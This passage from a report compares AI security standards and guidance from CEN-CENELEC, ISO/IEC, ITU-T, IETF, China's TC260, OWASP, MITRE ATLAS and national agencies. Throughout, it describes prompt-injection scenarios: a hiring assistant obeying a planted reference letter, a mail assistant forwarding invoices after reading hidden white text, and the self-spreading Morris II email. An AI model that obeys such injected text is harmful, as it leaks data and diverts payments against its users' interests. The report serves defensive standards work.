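The row on model flaws goes further than ISO/IEC 27090 or NIST's overlays, which both start from attacks. CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. But they add in a note that flaws exist independently of external attacks. Providers would do better to follow the note, because a company that counts a flaw only after someone exploits it will find it too late.

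### Generative AI and prompt injection

A separate subclause, 10.6, covers threats to generative models, including large language models. It is not divided into the five kinds of measure and is about a page long at most, which is very little for the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

The definitions are more helpful, and CEN and CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection. They also extend the definition of data poisoning to cover data that a system retrieves while in use, and they extend the definition of confidentiality attacks to cover the theft of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model.

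These broad definitions let a provider apply much of the grid to a language model, but they also overlap. Suppose a hiring assistant reads reference letters from a shared folder, and an applicant's friend plants a letter with hidden instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, and arguably also data poisoning, since the assistant retrieves the letter while in use. A provider that treats it only as poisoning might delete the letter and think the problem is solved, even though the assistant would be just as likely to follow the instructions in the next one.

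No heading in the testing clause mentions prompt injection. A provider could test for it under adversarial testing or red teaming, but two providers might choose differently, and one might overlook it.

The draft is written for language models that form part of a high-risk system, although others can use it too. By October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for developers of general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It points them instead to a code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model therefore has to deal with prompt injection under Article 15(5), even though the model's developer is better placed to reduce it.

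### "Objective criteria"

In the standard's scope, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. Such criteria would fill a gap, because neither ETSI nor NIST sets a pass mark for resistance to attack. Suppose a company tests its CV-screening model with 1,000 doctored CVs, and 60 wrongly reach the shortlist. With an objective criterion, two assessors working separately would agree on whether 60 is too many.

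The testing clause contains much of what such a judgement needs. It has headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined tests with red teams. It also covers when to test and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, which can determine whether a model passes. For example, an attacker with a copy of a CV-screening model can privately try thousands of versions of a CV, while an ordinary applicant learns only whether they got an interview.

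Subclause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, looks less promising. It shares a single page with two subclauses on testing and the start of the documentation clause, so it can hardly contain a pass mark for each attack and type of system. Clause 10 may include criteria for individual measures, but it has little room for them either. Providers most likely have to set and justify their own thresholds. That would be consistent with Article 9 of the Act, which requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

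On that reading, a criterion is "objective" if the provider sets it before the test and others can check the result against it. This still improves on ETSI's requirement to "withstand" attacks, because a company could not run the test first and then declare whatever result it got acceptable. But two companies could set very different thresholds and both conform, as with NIST's control on quality metrics.

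A principle in the introduction also lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they can justify those measures in their technical documentation. This makes sense because security techniques for AI are still developing, and a standard that insisted on one technique could soon be out of date. A company with no access to the inside of the model it uses might also be unable to follow such a standard.

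The provider is the first to judge what is attainable, and providers may assess their own conformity for most of the purposes on the Act's high-risk list, so an outsider might not read the provider's justification until something has gone wrong. If the standard has been cited by then, the regulator would also have to show that the justification was inadequate.

It is also unclear how binding the principle is. The drafting rules do not allow requirements in an introduction, yet CEN and CENELEC write that users need to interpret and apply the whole document in accordance with its principles. JTC 21 could solve both problems by moving the principle into clause 10 and specifying what counts as a justification. For example, it could require the provider to test the alternative against the same attack and record the result.

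### The boundary with conventional cyber security

CEN and CENELEC limit prEN 18282 to security problems that arise from AI. Conventional requirements for the infrastructure around a system "remain applicable" but are outside the draft's scope. The draft has no normative references, so a provider can conform to it without meeting ISO/IEC 27001. An annex recommends, but does not require, using an AI management system, following good software engineering practice and including AI in the organisation's information security management system.

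The scope of prEN 18282 used to be wider. In a notice inviting comments on the original proposal, BSI described a scope that included attempts to exploit vulnerabilities in "the underlying ICT infrastructure". SC 27 also narrowed the scope of ISO/IEC 27090, but the narrowing of prEN 18282 has more serious consequences because organisations are meant to use it to show compliance with a law.

The general requirement in Article 15(5) covers both AI vulnerabilities and conventional ones. If an attacker steals an administrator's password and replaces the CV-screening model with an altered copy, the attacker has changed the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, which the Act requires the system to resist. The attack counts as model poisoning under the draft's definitions, but the obvious remedy, better account security, is outside the draft's scope because it is a conventional measure.

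Annex ZA maps the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and this mapping would determine how far the presumption extends in such a case. Until the Commission has accepted the mapping, a provider should not assume that prEN 18282 covers everything in Article 15(5). The provider will also need a general security programme, for the same reasons as a user of ETSI's baseline.

The draft is also unclear about insiders. Like the Act, it refers to attempts by "unauthorized third parties", and an employee who poisons the company's own training data may not be a third party. Many of the measures in clause 10 would work against such an employee anyway, but a provider that reads the definition strictly might leave insiders out of its list of threats.

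### The Cyber Resilience Act as another route

Some providers will be able to meet Article 15's cyber security requirements through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Article 12 of that Act treats a product that is also a high-risk AI system as meeting those requirements on three conditions:

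- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, such as protection from unauthorised access.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Act's requirements, including those on security updates.
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

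The third condition prevents a manufacturer from relying on ordinary security alone. A company that sells its CV-screening model as software for employers to install could use this route, but it would still have to show it had dealt with poisoning and evasion. A recital to the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that the risk assessment should consider such attacks. prEN 18282 could therefore provide tests and evidence for this route too.

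Many high-risk systems cannot use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices or motor vehicles, which have their own rules, and it generally excludes software used purely as an online service. If the same company offered CV screening only through a website, it would probably have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

The two laws complement each other where both apply, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals with the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out. The Commission seems to have intended a close link from the start, since the scope in BSI's notice required the AI standard to take "due account" of the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which was then only a proposal. But standards for that Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives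 18 November 2026 as the publication date of the first standard written for it by CEN, CENELEC or ETSI.

### Faster drafting and its costs

The Commission first wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. According to ETUC, on 30 September their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.

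In mid-October the boards went further, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts, all already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry was positive. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the standard's next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

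CEN and CENELEC called the decision exceptional and temporary. They argued that working groups would still see the drafts and make final comments, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, because a few people can usually settle wording faster than a full committee, and others can object afterwards.

Postponing the comments is much harder to defend. Normally a national body can support a draft at the enquiry, ask JTC 21 to correct certain faults, and use the formal vote to check that it has. Under the new procedure, the body's support could put those faults into a standard that the Commission may then cite. If commenters showed that the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 were too vague, JTC 21 could publish the criteria unchanged and leave the problem for a later edition. National bodies that want changes therefore have a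 reason to vote against the draft, which could slow the process.

The experience with EN 18286 suggests that the formal vote is worth keeping. Its enquiry failed, so JTC 21 could not skip that vote and had to work through the comments first, yet CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard less than six months after the enquiry closed. A management standard may be easier to revise than one on attacks, but EN 18286 shows that correcting a draft need not take years.

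The openness of the process is also in dispute. On 12 May 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which handles risk and quality management. The group also sent a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect EU principles of transparency and participation, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

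The European Ombudsman acknowledged in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had clarified several aspects of its oversight. The Ombudsman nevertheless called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026). The complaint predates the faster procedure and does not focus on cyber security, but it matters for prEN 18282 too. A company whose employee helps write the acceptance criteria has an interest in how strict they are, and outsiders cannot take that into account if they do not know who the experts work for.

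### The 2026 enquiry and the postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date. The enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July in Lithuania, according to CEN-CENELEC, and until 15 July in Germany. Nordic standards bodies explained the draft and how to comment on it at SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026), a webinar on 22 June. They included Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of Working Group 5.

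The public catalogue entries for prEN 18282 give no result for the enquiry. The vote that failed in January was on the similarly numbered prEN 18286. In October, European Parliament Research still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre (JRC), gave the original start dates as two or three years after the Act took effect in August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU (2026) on 29 June, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

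The postponement spares providers from interpreting Article 15(5) without a standard, but people such as job applicants will wait longer for a legal guarantee that the systems used to assess them can resist manipulation. The postponement also weakens the case for skipping the formal vote, since the technical boards decided to skip it when the first duties were due in August 2026.

CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cyber security standard on 12 January 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite the new standard in mid-April, about seven and a half months before the first duties apply. Providers can start work from the draft, but they may have to redo some of that work if JTC 21 changes the text. The timetable still leaves some room for a formal vote if comments from the enquiry reveal serious faults.

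## Guidance from other standards bodies, security agencies and open communities

Organisations that cannot wait for NIST's overlays or prEN 18282 can get guidance from many other bodies. Much of the newest work concerns AI agents, for which ISO/IEC 27090 has no annex and NIST has published no overlay. Security agencies and open communities have already issued advice on agents, while the formal standards bodies are mostly still drafting theirs.

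### ITU-T: security requirements for AI systems

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its standards arm, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations, and Study Group 17 handles those on security. In June 2026 the group "determined" X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems (ITU-T, 2026). This means the group thinks the text is ready for member governments to review, so it is still a draft. Only people with an ITU account can read it.

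| Text | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| X.2211 | Security requirements for AI systems | Determined, June 2026 |
| X.2212 | Security of federated machine learning | Determined, June 2026 |
| X.2213 | Security guidelines for generative AI services | Determined, April 2026 |
| XSTR.AI-GSB | Security benchmarks for foundation models | Technical Report, agreed June 2026 |
| XSTR.se-AI | Security evaluation of AI technology | Technical Report, agreed December 2025 |

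ITU-T and ISO/IEC sometimes publish the same text under two numbers. Their joint standard on cloud security, X.1631 or ISO/IEC 27017, adapts the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 to cloud services. ITU-T (2025) approved a revision in December 2025. But ITU-T lists no ISO/IEC equivalent for X.2211, so a phone company may end up with two separate international documents on AI security. They will probably overlap, since X.2212 and Annex C of ISO/IEC 27090 both cover federated learning.

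Study Group 17 has many projects on AI agents but has finished very little of this work. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 projects related to agents, 17 of which began in June. Only X.2211, which covers AI systems in general, had reached determination. Some of the projects look hard to tell apart. For example, one will set "security requirements and guidelines" for AI agents, and another a "security framework and technical requirements" for autonomous AI agents. Across all its subjects, the group accepted 71 of the 78 new projects that members proposed in June, so a place on its work programme is weak evidence that anyone needs the standard.

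The group's AI unit also has a wide remit. ITU-T's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* covers the protection of AI systems, the criminal misuse of AI, and the use of AI for cyber defence. The unit is still exploring a separate control layer that would authorise each of an agent's actions according to the context. For the mail assistant with the hidden instructions, such a layer might allow messages to colleagues but block invoices to an unknown address. Somebody would have to write the rules for every action.

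Korea and China supplied about 68% of the 221 written contributions to the June meeting, counting shared ones as fractions, while the United States supplied one. These figures cover all the group's work, including quantum cryptography and connected cars. Still, the companies that build many of the most widely used models seem to do their standards work elsewhere.

In July the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) describes a focus group as the ITU's usual way of gathering experts before any formal standard exists. Any resulting standard is therefore some time away.

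### The IETF: identity and permissions for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that let computers communicate over the internet. Its work on agents mainly concerns how an agent proves what it is and what it may do. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose using existing standards. They start from OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an application limited access to an account without handing over their password, and WIMSE, an architecture for identifying programs that work across several systems. Under this approach, the mail assistant would have its own identity and permission to read messages, but it would need separate permission to send them.

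ITU-T has begun a report from the opposite premise. In the summary of its ATHENA project, it argues that existing identity systems are insufficient for autonomous agents because they were designed for people, devices and ordinary applications. The disagreement affects cost, because a company can extend its existing login system if Kasselman and colleagues are right but will need a new one if ITU-T is.

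Existing standards look adequate for a single assistant inside one company, but weaker when an agent passes a task to another company's agent, which passes part of it to a third. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), one participant in a July session warned that the permissions agents would pass along are very complicated, and that nobody had shown they could be handled safely. Another thought some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today.

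The session was meant to test support for a working group on agent protocols. Participants favoured forming one by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 said they would write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols, which is a warning sign for a standard that works only if many companies adopt it.

The proposed charter excluded the security of an agent's behaviour, and one participant objected. The exclusion is sensible for a protocol group, but it limits what such a group can offer against indirect prompt injection. Even if a protocol stopped impostors from posing as the mail assistant, the real assistant, with valid credentials, could still obey instructions in white text. A protocol could leave better evidence of what happened, and in November the IETF scheduled a session on forming another group, which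 would work on auditing.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has little formal standing because it is a proposal from individuals. The 1 June version was due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless the authors replaced it. However, the IETF's WIMSE group planned an extra meeting on the subject, according to its July notes.

Two other IETF groups do work loosely related to AI security. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that one is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, and the other a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. Both mainly help websites deal with AI, though developers get some benefit too, because a site that can recognise a developer's crawler has less reason to block it. Neither group is trying to protect models from attack.

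### China's TC260: a compulsory standard for agents

TC260 is China's national committee for cyber security standards. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The Chinese word for security also means safety, and much of the standard concerns the content of a model's output. In earlier guidance, from February 2024, the committee told providers to check at least 4,000 training items by hand and to find at least 96% of them free of listed kinds of illegal or harmful content. Neither ETSI nor NIST sets such a firm pass mark for anything. But reviewers judge the items by reading their content, so a carefully poisoned item might pass.

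In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI security with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports on the group's first meeting. SESEC is a project that European standards bodies and the European Commission help to fund.

The group discussed a compulsory national standard for agent applications on phones, on computers and in the cloud. China's internet regulator proposed it, and the phone company China Mobile is leading the drafting. Its planned provisions cover an agent's identity, its access to system functions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and emergency shutdown. NIST could take most of these controls from SP 800-53. The new element is that manufacturers, developers and operators would all have to comply, whereas NIST's overlays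 are voluntary for American companies.

Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is unclear, that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection is the strongest. A voluntary guide can still be useful with a vague definition because each reader decides whether it applies, but a company that must follow a compulsory standard needs to know whether, for example, a phone assistant that sets alarms counts as an agent.

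A separate proposal from TC260 covers the data that agents process. It would apply the same security requirements to derived data, such as a summary of a confidential contract, as to the original. It would also require a permission check each time an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Two people would have to verify some high-impact operations, much like the two-person control in SP 800-53.

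### IEEE and OASIS

The engineering association IEEE has published standards for particular kinds of AI. IEEE 3129-2023 covers robustness testing for image recognition services, and IEEE 2986-2023 recommends privacy and security practices for federated learning. Their narrow scope makes testing easier, because an assessor can compare two image classifiers on the same doctored pictures far more easily than two complete AI systems. Neither covers how an organisation should manage AI security as a whole.

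OASIS, a standards consortium, hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched in July 2024. A year later the coalition published principles for secure-by-design agents. Under these principles, people should remain accountable for agents, agents should have firm limits on what they can do, and records should let others verify what agents did. The principles are a coalition paper, not an OASIS Standard, and are too general to test conformity against. They are most useful as a sign that competing developers agree on the basic approach, which again starts with limiting permissions.

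### What security agencies have added

Agencies publish advice faster than SDOs because they need agreement only among themselves. All the documents below are voluntary.

| Document | Publisher | Date | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | February 2021 | C5, the same agency's criteria for cloud security |
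| Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI | ENISA | June 2023 | General cyber security practice, as the bottom layer |
| Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | October 2024 | Conventional security practice, with references to OWASP and MITRE |
| AI Data Security | Agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand | May 2025 | NIST standards, including those on cryptography |
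| Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | The same countries and Canada | 2026 | Existing security frameworks and access control |

*AI Data Security* covers three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which real-world data gradually stops resembling the data the model learned from. Drift can be mistaken for an attack. If the spam filter starts missing more junk mail, its operator needs to know whether somebody poisoned it or spammers changed their wording.

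The most useful advice deals with large public collections of training data, many of which contain only a list of web addresses. An attacker can wait until a listed site's domain name lapses, buy the name, and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the attacker's picture. The agencies advise people who compile such lists to publish a hash of each item, so that later users can discard anything that has changed. A hash can expose the swap before training starts, whereas ETSI's recommendation to record the address and date helps investigators afterwards. Checking hashes also rejects pictures that a site's owner has merely resized and, like ETSI's hashes for model components, misses any poisoning that happened before the hashes were made.

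In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the agencies treat agent security as part of ordinary cyber security and advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and limited access. A company might first let its mail assistant draft replies for an employee to send, and only later let it send routine ones. This fits the advice from Vassilev and colleagues to assume that a model will sometimes produce malicious output. It also means giving up some of the savings that led the company to buy an agent, so agencies can give this advice more easily than the companies selling agents can.

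In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (known as BSI, like the unrelated British standards body) published AIC4, which adds criteria for AI to C5, the office's existing catalogue for cloud services. An AI service has to meet both sets of criteria, and an outside auditor can report on both. Others have since taken the same approach. It avoids the weakness of ETSI's baseline, which an organisation could follow while its ordinary security was poor. However, AIC4 predates ChatGPT, so it gives little help with prompt injection. In August 2025, the German office and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published design principles for systems that use language models. They apply zero trust, an established approach in which no user or component gets access merely because it is inside the network. For the hiring assistant, this would mean checking every action that follows from a reference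 letter, even if the letter came from the company's own shared folder.

ENISA's framework has three layers, covering general cyber security, AI-specific measures, and measures for sectors such as energy or health. This is a sensible way to relate AI security to older standards, but ENISA mostly relies on other organisations' documents for the content. Singapore's guidelines cover the life cycle of an AI system, and a companion guide lists optional measures. In October 2025 Singapore's agency opened a consultation on a draft addendum about agents. Under the draft, owners should map an agent's workflow and find where untrusted material enters, which for the mail assistant would be every message from outside.

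### OWASP's guides and top-ten lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that began with web application security, publishes several overlapping guides to AI. The best known is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which volunteers first released in 2023. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, lists prompt injection first. A separate list for agents followed in December 2025, with the hijacking of an agent's goal as its first entry.

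A top-ten list gets attention. A developer who reads nothing else will at least learn about prompt injection, which none of ETSI's 72 provisions mentions by name. But the ranking rests largely on volunteers' judgement, and a company should not treat it as a measure of its own risks. Prompt injection may be a nuisance for a company whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours and has no access to other systems, while the same attack on a payments agent could be ruinous.

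OWASP's *AI Exchange* is much larger, at 383 pages by its own count, and covers all kinds of AI, including predictive models. GlobeNewswire's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (July 2025) put its length at 200 pages and announced a partnership with SANS, a security training company, to turn the material into a set of controls for access, data, deployment, inference, monitoring and governance. The growth suggests that the volunteers keep adding to the guide, though some of the additions may make it harder to use. A small start-up would need several days to read all of it.

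### How an attack gets into MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Both sort attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as access or theft) and techniques (how the attacker gets it). Security teams that already use ATT&CK can add the AI techniques to their existing work. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported from the 2023 summit that OWASP was collaborating with MITRE on ATLAS.

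Anyone can submit a technique or case study to ATLAS, and MITRE's staff review it before publishing it. ATLAS labels each technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, or "realised" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels are useful because most other documents describe all attacks in the same tone, so readers can't tell a laboratory result from a common attack.

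The case studies are similarly divided into incidents and exercises. In one incident, in March 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. This shows that poisoning by users can happen in practice. In an exercise called Morris II, researchers wrote an email that made a mail assistant leak data and pass the same instructions on to other assistants. The exercise shows only that self-spreading prompt injection can work under the researchers' conditions, but that is still a good reason to limit what an assistant can send.

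Neither kind of case shows how common an attack is, because companies seldom volunteer accounts of their own failures and researchers choose targets that make interesting demonstrations. A technique with five case studies may be easier to study than one with a single case, rather than more frequent. Someone estimating likelihood for an ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment can use ATLAS to show that an attack is possible, but the number of entries is not a sound basis for estimating how likely it is.

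### The AI Controls Matrix and its mappings

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It extends the association's Cloud Controls Matrix, which many cloud companies use to answer customers' security questions, so, like AIC4, it covers conventional and AI security in one document. It comes with a questionnaire that a supplier can fill in and publish.

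The association has mapped the matrix to other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AIC4. If the translation company already keeps records of its training data for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it can use the mapping to find the corresponding objective in the matrix and reuse the same evidence.

A mapping can also create false confidence, because two provisions may cover the same subject but differ in strength. For example, one document requires a company to test its model with hostile inputs, while another asks only for "verification and validation". A company that met the weaker provision and relied on the mapping might claim to meet the stronger one without running such tests. An assessor should read both provisions before reusing evidence. The association wrote the mappings itself, so they do not carry the authority of ISO or NIST, and they can go out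 of date when a mapped document is revised.

### How community material reaches formal standards

One route is a liaison, an official relationship that lets two organisations exchange documents and comments. In ISO and IEC, a liaison organisation can send experts to a working group but has no vote on the result. According to OWASP's *ISO Liaison Working Group*, the group aims to connect practitioners' guidance with ISO's frameworks. Van der Veer's *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024) reports that by July 2024, OWASP had liaisons with enough standards bodies that its board wanted a project to coordinate them.

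A liaison does not guarantee much cooperation. On 26 June 2026, Study Group 17 wrote to the IETF about the group's agent projects and asked for a table, by 31 August, matching them to the IETF's work. ITU-T dates the reply to 1 September. The two bodies had been discussing agents in parallel, and at the IETF's July session the chair of Study Group 17 asked participants to use the ITU's work and not to redefine identity and semantics. But the IETF does not have to agree, and it has reason to prefer its own protocols.

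People who work on several documents probably spread knowledge between them more effectively than letters do, and nobody has to arrange it. OWASP's *Connect with us* lists van der Veer, Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, as the founder of the AI Exchange, a member of the working groups on ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091, and co-editor and expert in the group writing the security standard for the EU's AI Act. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the guide that became ETSI's TR 104 128, is listed as a contributor to the AI Exchange.

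Citation is the least binding way for a standard to use outside guidance. ETSI cites the AI Exchange under most of its principles, but only as an informative reference, which developers can ignore.

### OWASP's contribution to ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282

OWASP makes strong claims about its influence on standards. It says the AI Exchange "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft standard for the AI Act, and the 2025 announcement with SANS said that OWASP's content "feeds straight into" such standards. Van der Veer (2025) reported success in contributing the AI Exchange's framework to ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standard in a February 2025 email to OWASP's board, *OWASP's role in standardization*.

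There is good evidence that OWASP took part. Van der Veer's slides from February 2024 listed his roles in both projects well before either text was final, and OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* lists contributing to ISO/IEC 27090 as an aim. OWASP's list of contributors also credits someone with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, when prEN 18282 was at public enquiry.

The extent of OWASP's influence is much less certain, because nearly every account of it comes from OWASP or its project's founder. ISO and IEC do not credit authors, so readers cannot tell which sentences came from OWASP. OWASP says it contributed more pages to ISO/IEC 27090 than the whole enquiry draft contained, so the committee must have condensed, merged or dropped much of what it received. The phrase "feeds straight into" is therefore misleading, since OWASP's material had to get past other experts, several rounds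 of comments and the votes of national bodies.

Van der Veer wrote in the email that the working group had approved prEN 18282, the AI Act standard, and that it had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. The formal public enquiry began 15 months later, in May 2026, so the email must refer to an earlier draft. The current text may contain more or less of OWASP's material than that draft did. OWASP's people helped to write both documents and supplied material for them, but nobody outside the process can say how much of that material remains.

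The overlap of people also affects how to interpret agreement between documents. ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and the AI Exchange recommend many similar measures, but the groups behind them shared at least one expert, and the European draft borrowed a definition from the ISO/IEC one. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the measures work than if three groups had reached the same conclusions separately, though it does make the documents easier to use together.

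### Speed, procedure and commercial interests

Open communities publish guidance faster than formal standards bodies. OWASP released its list for agents ten months before ISO and IEC published their standard, which has no annex on agents.

The drawback is that the text keeps changing and gets fewer checks. If the hospital's contract requires its chatbot supplier to "follow the OWASP AI Exchange", the two sides may later disagree about whether that means the 200-page version from July 2025 or the later 383-page one. A contract should name a dated version. There is also no formal vote, so much depends on whether the project's leaders listen to objections.

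Commercial influence is a concern. OWASP invites organisations to sponsor the AI Exchange, and its contributors include an employee of HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. Employees of companies including Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity services, wrote the IETF draft on agents. People who build defences for a living know a lot about attacks, so excluding them would make the guidance worse, but they may give too much space to problems their products solve. Readers should be especially careful where a document recommends an extra product, such as a prompt filter, but barely covers removing a permission, which costs almost nothing and earns vendors no money.

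Formal procedure does not remove this problem, because companies also employ many of the experts on ISO, IEC and European committees. The public cannot readily find out which companies employ the experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the standard with legal effect. The open communities are better on this point: OWASP lists many contributors' names, employers and contributions on its website, and the IETF lists the authors' employers at the top of each draft. A reader can see, for example, that a HiddenLayer employee worked on the AI Exchange's section on development security, and can read that section with more suspicion.

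## How much existing cyber standards already cover: two attacks compared

### ENISA's 2023 analysis

In March 2023, two years before ETSI published its first requirements for AI, ENISA released an analysis of how much of AI security existing standards covered. In it, Bezombes and colleagues asked how far general standards need adapting to AI, and whether the adapted versions would be enough. They sorted attacks by the three traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and judged ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 relevant to all three. They also included ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, partly because a company that checks the quality of its data has some protection against poisoning.

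They concluded that general standards either apply to AI already or can apply once somebody explains how. Their example is data poisoning. Quality assurance standards deal with "data manipulation", but they won't mention that a measure against it also works against poisoning. A short piece of guidance could explain the connection.

Bezombes and colleagues were less confident that guidance would be enough, partly because the right measures depend on the system. Some models are so opaque that ordinary software quality checks may not work well. Systems that keep learning while in use are easy to poison, because incoming data is very hard to check in real time. Research results on attacks and defences are often not comparable, so a committee can't always tell what works under which conditions.

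They did suggest one way to notice an attack. If a spam filter's operator knows what share of junk mail the filter usually catches, a sudden drop may point to an attack. They added that this works better against large attacks than narrow ones.

The analysis is a careful expert reading and gives no measured scores. The text of many standards still in development was almost impossible to get, so those were judged only by title. The table of example attacks has no entry for prompt injection, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT was then about four months old. ISO, IEC and ETSI have since published much of the guidance the analysis called for. Working through particular attacks makes it easier to judge whether that guidance is enough.

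### An office assistant reads a hidden instruction

The first example is the mail assistant that forwards invoices to an outsider after reading a line of white text in an email.

The table lists eight measures against this attack. "Reused" means an older control works as written once the company applies it to the assistant. "Adapted" means an older control has to cover something it did not cover before. "New" means there is no older control for the measure. For ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, the entries give the relevant clause. NIST has not drafted its overlay for generative AI, so the NIST column combines SP 800-53 with the outline for predictive AI.

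| Measure | ISO/IEC 27002 | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | Old or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the assistant can open and send | 5.15, 8.3 | Clause 5 | AC-6 | 5.1.2-6 | 10.6 | Reused |
| Stop confidential files from leaving | 8.12 | Clause 5 | SC-7(10) | 5.2.1-4 | No specific heading | Reused |
| Check the assistant's supplier | 5.19 to 5.23 | Clause 5 | SR-6 | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7 | Outside scope | Reused |
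| Require approval for mail to outsiders | 5.3 | Clause 7 | AC-3(2) | 5.1.4-3 | 10.6 | Adapted |
| Log what the assistant reads and does | 8.15 | Clause 7 | AU-2 | 5.4.2-1 | 10.6 | Adapted |
| Test it with hidden instructions | 8.29 | Clause 7 | CA-8, SA-11(5) | 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2 | 11.5, 11.8 | Adapted |
| Plan for a hijacked assistant | 5.24, 5.26 | Clause 7 | IR-4, IR-8 | 5.2.2-5 | 10.6 | Adapted |
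| Keep the model from obeying outside text | None | Clause 7 | SI-10 is the closest | 5.2.1-4.1 is the closest | 10.6 | New |

A company with a well-run ISO/IEC 27001 programme already has the staff and tools for the first three measures. Control 8.12, on preventing data leaks, is particularly useful because a filter that blocks invoices to unknown addresses works equally well against a hijacked assistant and a careless employee. The filter will also block the first invoice to every new customer, so somebody has to handle the exceptions.

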